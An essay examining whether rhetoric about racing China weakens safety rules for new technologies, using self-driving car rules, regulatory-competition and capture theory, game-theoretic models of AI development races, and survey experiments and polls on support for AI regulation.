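# Does race rhetoric weaken safety rules for new technologies? Evidence from vehicles, drones, biotechnology, finance and AI

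## What the claim says and how it can be tested

People who oppose a safety rule for a new technology often argue that it will let a rival country get ahead. On 24 April 2025, the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the United States was "in a race with China to out-innovate, and the stakes couldn't be higher" as he announced changes to the federal rules on self-driving cars. The changes would make more vehicles eligible for exemptions and "streamline" crash reporting. In the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025), the U.S. Department of Transportation also promised to uphold safety.

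Arguments of this kind are now routine in debates over artificial intelligence (AI). Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, collect examples from Congress, the cabinet and the technology lobby, including Senator Ted Cruz's remark that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

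Critics think race rhetoric is harmful. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that this belief has narrowed what American lawmakers are willing to consider. This causal claim is hard to establish, because a rule that loosens while politicians talk of a race may have loosened for other reasons. Established firms may have wanted the change, the regulator may have lacked the means to maintain the rule, or the hazard may have turned out smaller than feared.

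### The talk and the competition

Race rhetoric means public argument that a rule should be eased, delayed, dropped or hurried because a rival country or jurisdiction will otherwise get ahead. The definition includes hurrying because a government may rush a rule through to give its own firms a legal route to market before a rival's firms have one.

Countries can compete without race rhetoric. Two states that fear each other may both deploy a weapon before testing it properly because waiting is dangerous; *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes such incentives. Race rhetoric can also greatly exaggerate a rival's position. The United States and the Soviet Union were competing, but American fears of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour were wrong. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four intercontinental missiles, against about forty American ones,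 according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of the race narrative separately from those of a real race. The distinction also matters for safety rules. If a government eases a standard because foreign firms are taking its market, it might have done so without any race rhetoric, and the rhetoric would be only a symptom of the competition. Arbel and Tokson add that rhetoric may create the race it describes, because each side speeds up when it hears the other's rhetoric and sees its spending. Rhetoric could then weaken rules indirectly, through competition that it helped to start. A researcher who compares only countries under equal competitive pressure would miss that effect.

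### Where a rule can loosen

A safety rule is a binding requirement meant to protect people from harm caused by a technology. In finance, the term covers rules that protect customers and keep firms solvent. Loosening is any change that lowers a safety rule's requirements, narrows whom it covers, reduces what firms must report or weakens enforcement. Loosening can happen in five places.

- Text: the government repeals the rule or rewrites it to ask for less. President Trump's revocation of the Biden executive order that required safety reports from AI companies is a plain case.
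- Exemptions: the rule stands for everyone else, but some operators get permission to ignore it. The 2025 vehicle framework worked partly this way, and Condon (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described the added exemptions as a way to help American carmakers compete with Chinese rivals.
- Reporting duties: firms may do what they did before but tell the regulator less about it. What the department called streamlining was a cut in the crash data that companies must send, according to Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here’s Why That Matters*.
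- Enforcement: not a word of the rule changes, while inspectors visit less often or the agency stops issuing fines.
- Timing: the requirement survives and the date on which it starts to bind moves back.

Most of this does not appear in statutes. Regulators can also loosen one part of a rule and keep the rest. According to Abiri, China's 2023 measures on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing and an accuracy clause that firms could not realistically have met, but kept algorithm filings, security assessments and strict content rules.

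The Chinese case raises a further difficulty because the licensing clause existed only in a draft and never bound anyone. Its failure therefore did not weaken an existing rule. The proposal may have been badly designed, or may have had no chance of passing regardless of what anyone said about rivals. Its failure can still leave people less safe, but anyone who claims this has to argue that the clause would otherwise have passed, and say in what form.

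An agency can decide faster without lowering its standard, for example by hiring more reviewers or no longer asking for the same document twice. The rule is looser only if a product that would have failed under the old procedure could pass under the new one. Similarly, preemption, where a national law overrides state or local law, loosens protection only where the national law requires less than the laws it displaces.

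### Four explanations

Suppose that a safety rule has in fact loosened, and that race rhetoric surrounded the change. One explanation is that the rhetoric persuaded. Officials or voters came to believe that the rule would cost the country its lead, and acted on the belief. Persuasion in the strict sense may ask too much, however. *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007), *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007)

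 recasts rhetoric as a form of coercion. An official who still thinks the rule sound may drop it because defending it in public now sounds like taking China's side. Nor does the speaker have to be sincere. A lobbyist who believes none of it can still win the vote, and if the vote would otherwise have gone the other way, the rhetoric changed the rule.

Another explanation attributes the outcome to incumbents, meaning established firms, professions or user groups with a stake in the existing rules, whether they want them looser or stricter. Both a carmaker that wants robotaxis on the road and a taxi drivers' union that wants them off it are incumbents. On this account, incumbents would have got the same result without the race rhetoric, which is only cover. Where this happens persistently, political scientists call it capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of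 the public. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, includes "the intent and action of the industry itself", so showing that the industry benefited is not enough. Their *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) notes that generations of research have offered evidence of partial association or correlation, which does not meet that standard.

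The details of a policy change can help show whether the stated reason for it was sincere or a pretext. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, gives the example of George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts, which the administration sold partly as a quick stimulus. Most of the money came late and went to wealthy people, who were the least likely to spend it. Changes to safety rules can be tested the same way. If policymakers relaxed a rule to keep up with China, the relief should go to firms that face Chinese competitors and cover the activities in which they compete.

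Regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money and legal powers a regulator has to write and enforce rules, may affect safety rules more than anyone's arguments do. An agency with too few engineers to write a standard for cars without steering wheels may grant exemptions instead, even if nobody there wants weaker protection. Low capacity can also have the opposite effect, leaving an old, strict rule in place for years because no one has time to replace it.

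Finally, regulators may have changed the rule because they learned more about the hazard. Trials, accidents and years of operation can show that a hazard is smaller or larger than they first thought. This explanation is rather too easy to apply in hindsight. Jacobs warns that theories of learning seldom specify how much failure, or how dramatic a failure, should change minds, and without such a threshold almost any reversal can be described as learning.

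The four explanations lead one to expect different things.

| Explanation | Timing | Who supports the change | Countries with the same rhetoric and different institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric persuades | The talk spreads before officials settle on the change, with no new lobbying or data in between | People without a stake, including former defenders of the rule, switch sides and cite the rival in private too | Rules tend to move the same way, though further where advocates have easy access to decision-makers |
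| Incumbents get what they want | Their request is older than the talk and once came with other arguments | Support follows who gains and who loses money | Rules follow the wishes of each country's incumbents, and stay strict where strictness pays them |
| Capacity decides | The change follows budget cuts, new powers, lost staff or a backlog | Regulators ask for it themselves, citing workload or legal limits | Outcomes differ with the regulators' means, however similar the speeches |
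| New evidence decides | The change follows trials, accidents or accumulated data, and may go in either direction | Safety specialists support it even when they have nothing to gain | Rules converge where regulators accept the same data, including in countries without the talk |

Whether someone supports a change is most informative when their beliefs and interests favour different positions. Jacobs cites Andrew Bennett's work on Soviet and Russian military interventions, which found that veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the strongest opponents within the military of the later war in Chechnya. The army as an organisation stood to gain from fighting, so the veterans' experience explains their opposition better than institutional interest does. For safety rules, comparable cases would be a firm that argues against loosening a rule when it would profit from the change, or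 a safety official who accepts a looser rule against the agency's interests.

The comparison between countries is easier to misread. Jacobs describes Margaret Weir's study of how Keynesian economics, the doctrine that governments should spend to counter slumps, influenced policy in the United States and Britain. Political appointees brought it into American government quickly, but it never gained a secure hold. In Britain, a closed Treasury kept it out until the Second World War, after which it dominated policy for thirty years. The ideas mattered in both countries, but their influence took a different course under different institutions. So if race rhetoric is the same in two countries and only one loosens its rule, the rhetoric was not enough by itself, but it may still have been necessary in the country that loosened its rule.

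### Why the evidence is hard to read

The claim that race rhetoric loosened a rule implies that the rule would have been stricter without the rhetoric. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so researchers have to approximate it by comparing similar countries or moments, running experiments on opinion, or reconstructing a decision step by step, a method called process tracing.

These approximations are weak because the suspected causes tend to occur together. Firms that want a looser rule also pay for the rhetoric. Presidents appoint officials who already share their views, so an official's beliefs and career interests favor the same choice. The April 2025 framework is an example. Duffy spoke of a race. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, called the news "unequivocally good – and overdue" in its *Statement on New NHTSA AV Framework* (2025), which suggests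 that the industry already wanted the change. The association also said that the technology works, which is a claim about evidence. The department said it was removing duplicative reports, which an overstretched regulator might well want to do. None of these explanations rules out the others.

Reverse causation makes the claim harder still to test, because officials may decide first and find the rhetoric afterwards. Politicians have good reason to present a decision as serving the nation, whatever their motive, and Jacobs points out that this incentive persists in memoirs and interviews. They can also use an idea already in circulation as a "hook" for a policy chosen for other reasons. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said of Washington in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The remark is consistent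 with rhetoric being cover for something people already wanted, but also with rhetoric having an effect, since the thing might not get done without the word.

A speech launching a finished policy is therefore weak evidence of what caused it, although The Hill infers a cause from such a speech in its headline, *Rules on self-driving cars loosened in bid to challenge China*. Better evidence comes from earlier in the process and from less public settings. Jacobs looks for the stage at which an option disappeared and asks who was involved by then. In Britain in the 1920s, Conservative ministers proposed a fully funded pension scheme. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they did not trust politicians to leave the money alone, and nobody in government seems to have considered it again. Since the ministers had proposed the less popular option despite having elections to win,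 Jacobs concludes that the officials' beliefs influenced the outcome more than electoral calculation did. Even this kind of evidence can mislead, because officials may drop an option that they expect their superiors to refuse. Sometimes the records are closed, and Abiri concedes that scholars studying China must infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of the rules.

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts such evidence into four tests by what it can prove. A "straw in the wind" slightly shifts the odds that an explanation is right. A minister's public mention of China is one example. A "hoop" is a test that an explanation must pass to survive. For example, persuasion fails as an explanation of a decision if officials had settled on the change before anyone raised the rival. A "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation, though its absence does not refute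 it. An example would be minutes in which a defender of the rule gives way and names the rival as the reason. The strongest test, "doubly decisive", confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. A single piece of evidence rarely does this in social science, so researchers usually have to combine several.

Another problem is the selection of cases. In the best-known ones, a politician invoked a rival and a rule was weakened or dropped. Rules that survived the same rhetoric, and rules that were loosened without it, get less attention, but both are needed for comparison. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation after supporters warned of losing to China. The measure did not become law, so a list of successful deregulations would omit it. Jacobs notes that picking the cases in which ideas were most likely to matter will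 overstate their general influence, and suggests choosing cases with widely varying outcomes instead. A hard test is to take decisions that material interests seem to explain completely and look for signs that beliefs also shaped them. Cases in which powerful incumbents wanted to keep the strict rule are also useful, because the rhetoric then conflicts with their financial interests.

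## What theories of competition and lobbying predict

Economists and political scientists call it regulatory competition when governments adjust their rules, downwards or upwards, in response to the rules of rivals. Race rhetoric usually assumes the adjustment is downwards, with a country that has strict rules losing business to one with laxer rules and having to loosen its own.

### Races to the bottom and to the top

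The "race to the bottom" argument starts from the fact that companies and capital can move. To attract or keep investment, a government lowers the cost of doing business, for example by weakening labour or environmental standards. Its rivals do the same, and each round leaves people with less protection. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, trace the idea to American corporate law. A company can get its charter in any state and operate in all the others, so states relaxed their chartering rules to attract the revenue, and Delaware won by offering the rules that suited managers best.

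A corporate charter is unusually easy to move because the company's factories and customers stay where they are. Most safety rules apply to things that cost more to relocate. Vogel and Kagan cite an argument by Debora Spar and David Yoffie that multinational firms are most likely to lead countries to weaken their rules when four conditions hold together. Few industries meet all four conditions, which are that the product or its key inputs are much the same everywhere, differences between countries are large, sunk costs are small, and transaction costs are small.

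David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can also pull standards up. He named this the California effect, after the state that led the others on car emissions from the early 1970s. When a large, rich market sets strict standards, foreign firms have to meet them to sell there. Once those firms have paid for the redesign, they have two reasons to lobby their own government to adopt the same standards. Making one version of the product is cheaper than making two, and strict standards at home burden competitors who have not yet adapted.

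The California effect depends on the big markets wanting strict rules, which holds fairly well for consumer and environmental standards because richer countries tend to demand them. In finance and telecommunications, a rich country may prefer looser rules and export those instead. Compliance must also cost firms less than they save by making a single version. Vogel's book dealt mainly with traded products. A rule about how a company tests self-driving cars on local roads does not apply to exported cars, so exporters have less reason to want it copied. Tests of the theory have given mixed results. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* reports supporting evidence from developing countries' car exports, but Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, found that California played at best a minor role in other states'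 spending on pollution control.

The part of this literature most relevant to race rhetoric is about governments' fear of losing competitiveness. Vogel and Kagan note that even if competition does not force governments to lower their standards, this fear may make them hesitate to adopt the stricter standards their citizens want, and that unwarranted fear can have the same effect. Critics of globalisation call this "political drag". It is hard to measure because it would show up as rules that were never written.

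### Organised interests and cautious agencies

Theories of lobbying attribute weak safety rules to domestic causes. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A regulation that is worth millions to a handful of firms may cost each consumer only a few dollars, so the firms learn what is at stake and organise, while consumers have too little to gain from even finding out.

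One of his examples was truck weight limits, which look like a safety measure. By the early 1930s every American state had them, and trucks were taking freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because the average rail haul was long. The railways' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

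Incumbents will therefore often want strict rules, as long as the rules fall on somebody else. This can be true even of rules that protect people. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from economist Sam Peltzman: proving that a new drug is safe costs a small innovator relatively more than a large company, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. An incumbent that benefits from a rule in this way has little reason to use race rhetoric against it, unless it can get relief for itself while the rule still applies to newcomers.

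In Peltzman's softer version of Stigler's theory, several organised groups compete and bargain over a rule, and the industry is only the one that officials can be relied on to hear. He also admits, in an essay in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), that economists still have no good theory of why regulation begins or ends. His own experience shows the problem. In 1971 he sat on a White House committee that wanted to deregulate rail and road freight. Gerald Ford, then House minority leader, summoned its members and told them to stop, because most representatives had truckers and a Teamsters union branch in their districts. Four years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a top priority, and within five years Congress had passed everything on the committee's list.

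The truckers still had every reason to object, but according to Peltzman, politicians had new reasons to change the rules. High inflation had made falling freight prices politically valuable, and Congress was paying billions to cover the losses of a nationalised railway. Lobbying alone would not easily explain this case. When a long-stable rule suddenly gives way against the wishes of a strong lobby, something other than lobbying has changed, which may be race rhetoric but may also be a budget deficit.

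Regulators have interests of their own. Daniel Carpenter, who wrote *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that agencies protect their reputations because their power depends on whether legislators, companies, doctors and the public think they are competent. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the deaths draw wide attention, but few people notice when a good drug arrives a year late. The agency therefore tends to be cautious. Race rhetoric could weaken that caution by making delay more visible, since critics can then blame the agency for handing an industry to China. It could also have no effect if the agency still fears a fatal accident more.

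Carpenter's essay for ProMarket criticises Stigler for inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits. The drug companies that stood to gain most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both. A regulator can favour large, old firms without any lobbying, because it has more data on them and so is less uncertain about what they will do. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fitted the FDA's behaviour much better than Stigler's did. A transport agency might likewise grant most of its exemptions to big carmakers even if none of them had lobbied for it.

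### Two models of a technology race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

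Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

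With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each take half of full precautions (*s* = 0.5), and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the probability is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity is halved, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

If the same two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. In 2013 it seemed realistic to assume that teams knew nothing about capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers can now compare their released models on public tests, so the case where teams can see each other's capabilities is probably closer to reality.

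Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would lower *e* or *n*. They also suggest steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage. More teams usually mean more danger. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger by making it likelier that the winner is strong enough not to need to take risks.

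Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace the teams with firms that have limited resources. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

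Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

The same threshold complicates the popular policy of restricting computing power. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the threshold. With few competitors, better-funded firms may be safer because they can pay for safety work alongside development, so a restriction could backfire. The model gives some support to mergers, a cautious public AI project, and commitments that rivals find credible. It also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule lets each spend on safety without falling behind.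 Industry pressure therefore need not favour looser rules, even in a race.

Results like these depend on the assumptions. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by one of the three economists behind the 2026 model, models players who push a dangerous activity towards an unknown threshold. It finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can rush a product to market but can also delay it, because firms may wait to learn from a rival's mistakes.

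This work gives race rhetoric some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long three competing labs would take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative calibration, they take 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule sets their pace. When one lab slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. A government that restrains only its own firms faces a similar problem. But in that calibration, restraint by one lab still reduces the risk somewhat, and a common rule reduces it far more. The argument therefore supports an agreement with the rival country at least as well as it supports dropping domestic safety rules.

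*Racing to the Precipice* and the 2026 AGI model both describe competition, but neither includes rhetoric about it, such as politicians telling the players that they are losing. The players know the payoffs. If rhetoric were added, speeches that present a rival's success as a catastrophe might, for instance, raise *e*.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to modelling the effect of rhetoric, because in part of its analysis the outcome depends on what each firm believes about the other. Once the danger is high enough, a rational firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too, but it may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but with moderate trust the firms may also stop at once. The model may also apply to states such as the United States and China, and "they will never stop" is a common line in race rhetoric. If people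 believed it, the loss of trust could produce the self-fulfilling race that Arbel and Tokson warn about. That is an extrapolation, because the model does not include rhetoric either.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little behavioural evidence. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove unsafe choices more than their general taste for risk did. Because participants actually fell behind in the game, the experiment does not show whether just telling people they are behind would have the same effect.

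### When rhetoric could tip a decision

A simple inequality shows how the various causes might combine. It is an illustration made for this text, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a government keeps a strict rule only if

*cB* > *g* + *k*

Here *B* is the safety benefit of the rule and *c* is the share of that benefit the regulator can secure. On the other side, *g* is what officials believe the country would gain by having looser rules than a rival, and *k* is the pressure from firms to loosen the rule.

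| Situation | *B* | *c* | *g* | *k* | *cB* | *g* + *k* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Rule stays |
| Rhetoric raises the believed gain | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Rule falls |
| Firms press hard, no believed gain | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 | Rule falls |
| Regulator loses capacity | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Rule falls |
| Trials show a smaller hazard | 3.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | Rule falls |

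The rule falls in four of the five cases, but rhetoric is the cause in only one. Someone who heard the same speeches in every case and saw only the outcomes could not tell which case was which.

Rhetoric changes the decision in the second row because the rule had a margin of only 1. If the safety benefit were 8, the rule would stay in place despite the same speeches, since 8 is more than 6. The speeches would also have no effect if officials did not believe them, because *g* would stay at 3. In this illustration, rhetoric matters only near the threshold and only if it is believed. A statistical study that averages over hundreds of rules could find almost no effect even if rhetoric had decided a few important ones.

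Rhetoric and lobbying can also bring down a rule together. Suppose rhetoric raises *g* from 3 to 3.5 and lobbying raises *k* from 1 to 1.75. Neither change would be enough alone, but together they raise the total to 5.25 and the rule falls. The outcome can't be attributed to only one of them, because the rule would have survived if either had been absent. This is more likely when regulators are weak. At *c* = 0.9 the margin shrinks to 0.5, so a smaller increase is enough.

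Either term on the right can be negative. If incumbents profit from a strict rule, as a taxi drivers' union might from a ban on robotaxis, *k* is negative, and race rhetoric has to overcome their resistance before it can weaken the rule. When the California effect is strong, *g* should be negative because looser rules at home would hurt exporters, but race rhetoric might still persuade officials that *g* is positive.

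### Rhetoric that nobody has to believe

The condition about belief is open to a serious objection, because rhetoric can have an effect without changing anyone's beliefs about the rival. It can put pressure on officials who still think the rule is sound, bring allies together, or give officials a reason they can state in public.

Political scientists call some alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and illegal sellers who both wanted bans on legal alcohol. Vogel and Kagan use the phrase for environmentalists and regulated firms that jointly demand stricter standards. A coalition for looser rules can form in the same way. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that pausing AI development for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and notes that people in Congress and the private sector often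 cite the race with China to argue for light regulation. Someone who worries about Chinese power and a company that wants lower costs can support the same policy without either changing their views. In the illustration, *g* stays at 3, but an alliance that raises *k* from 1 to 2.5 is enough to bring the rule down.

An acceptable public reason can matter just as much. In the 1960s the United States limited oil imports, officially to secure supplies in case of war, and the quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. Stigler thought the official reason would get "uproarious laughter at the Petroleum Club". He argued that a tariff would have served defence at a lower cost, because the money would have gone to the treasury, so the choice of quotas showed that the policy was meant to benefit the oil industry. But he also thought voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed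 vote. If he was right about that, the industry needed a reason the public would accept, and national defence was a good one even if the industry itself didn't believe it. We can't tell from who gained and who lost whether the quotas would have survived without that reason.

The threshold still applies to rhetoric of this kind, which can change a rule only when a coalition is already nearly strong enough to change it or an official is nearly willing to. To learn whether the China argument changed a rule in this way, researchers would have to find out who joined the campaign after the argument appeared and whether officials had been holding back until they had a respectable public justification.

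## Survey experiments and polls on whether the argument persuades

If race rhetoric works by persuasion, people who hear it should become less willing to support safety rules. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment, in which they show the argument to a random half of a sample and ask everyone the same question about the rule. Because chance decides who reads the argument, a clear difference between the halves is probably its effect. An ordinary poll can show how many people support a rule, but not how many would have supported it if politicians had never mentioned China.

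### The 2019 arms race experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment of this kind on 2,000 Americans and published it in 2019, years before chatbots made AI a mainstream political issue. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their survey report, all participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The other three groups each read a short news article:

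- The first article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the country should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

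The article about staying ahead had little effect on either answer. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking article contained the same warning but had no clear effect, so the Musk result calls for some caution, especially since it was the only clear one among six comparisons.

Neither statement was about a domestic safety rule, though the second mentioned common safety standards as one possible form of cooperation with China. A person can want more military spending and also want strict rules for self-driving cars. The control group had also just read about an arms race, so the experiment could measure only the added effect of an explicit call to stay ahead, not the effect of the news of the race itself.

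Americans may also be more ready now to believe that their country is behind. In the 2019 survey, 10% rated American AI research the best in the world and 7% said the same of China's. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a direct comparison from June 2026, in which 36% of adults said China was more advanced and 12% said the United States was. A third were unsure. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not measure a trend, but many voters already believe China is ahead when a politician warns them of it today.

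### Polls that set safety against the race

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents, but even with the trade-off stated, more Republicans supported it than opposed it. Swartz is the firm's head of product and names no outside sponsor.

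The firm had found a similar result in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in both parties still wanted the rules, even though most voters in the survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

These questions favor race rhetoric in one respect, because they present its premise unchallenged. In a real debate, someone would reply that the rule is only a small burden or that China has rules of its own. Voters who heard no such reply still chose stricter rules. But one sentence in a questionnaire is much weaker than months of speeches by politicians whom voters trust.

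Two Fox News polls allow a rough comparison of questions with and without China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 of 1,001 registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covers a May 2026 poll of 1,002 voters, whose question did not mention China. In that poll, 80% thought regulation should put protecting the public first, including 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, and 19% preferred promoting innovation. If mentioning China greatly weakened support for caution, the December figure would probably be lower. However, the questions also differed in other ways, and news in the five months between the polls may have changed opinions.

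Other polls ask people to rate each goal separately. In September 2026, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center found that 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats holding this view.

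A March 2026 survey produced a similar ranking, with AI guardrails more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, notes that the Human Artistry Campaign commissioned it. The campaign is a coalition of creative organisations whose members include actors, musicians and writers, and AI threatens many of their jobs. The survey also measured support for each goal separately, so a respondent could have endorsed both.

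Many people support both AI oversight and American leadership in AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. When rating importance out of 10, 78% gave oversight of the most capable AI systems at least a 6, and 72% did the same for American leadership in AI, so at least half must have rated both that highly. The researchers also asked whom people would trust to run advanced systems. Those more worried about Chinese dominance were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no more likely to answer that oversight was unnecessary. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that fear of China and support for oversight are compatible.

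Sponsors with other interests have reported different findings. TechNet, a technology industry group, polled 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. It reported that almost 70% were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI, and that 68% agreed that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. Neither result contradicts Change Research's, because a voter can worry about foreign progress and still want strict federal rules.

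Polling by America's New Majority Project comes closer to counter-evidence. A plurality agreed that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. The project concluded that this threat "can soften support for restrictions", although rapid development remained a minority position. To measure such softening, however, a pollster would have to ask comparable groups about restrictions with and without mentioning the threat.

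Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Daniel Colson, who directs the AIPI, an advocacy group that polls on AI policy, told TIME that people find both stopping AI and giving industry free rein unacceptable. When his group's polls offered development with guardrails as a third option, respondents overwhelmingly chose it. If a question has only two answers, these people are counted on one side or the other, and the results don't show their preference for guardrails.

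Even voters who accept the argument may not want looser rules. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their reasoning matches the economic models in which a common rule works better than restraint by one side. Republicans in general are less keen on international cooperation. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 6 in 10 Republicans preferred that the United States act independently on AI regulation, while 6 in 10 Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries.

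### How far a message can move support for regulation

An experiment on a different argument gives some idea of how easily opinions on AI regulation change. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy and speeds the shift away from fossil fuels, two read that it consumes as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read neither. Within each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a journalist. Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged about 42.

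| Message | Change in belief that AI helps the environment | Change in support for regulation | One-sided *p* for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.5 | −4.2 | 0.069 |
| Negative | −29.4 | +5.4 | 0.027 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large in the predicted direction if the message had no effect. By the usual 5% standard, the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the negative message raised support for regulation, but not that the two versions of the positive message, combined, lowered it, although the paper's abstract reports a reduction. The journalist's version alone did meet the standard, with support falling by 6.0 points (*p* = 0.034).

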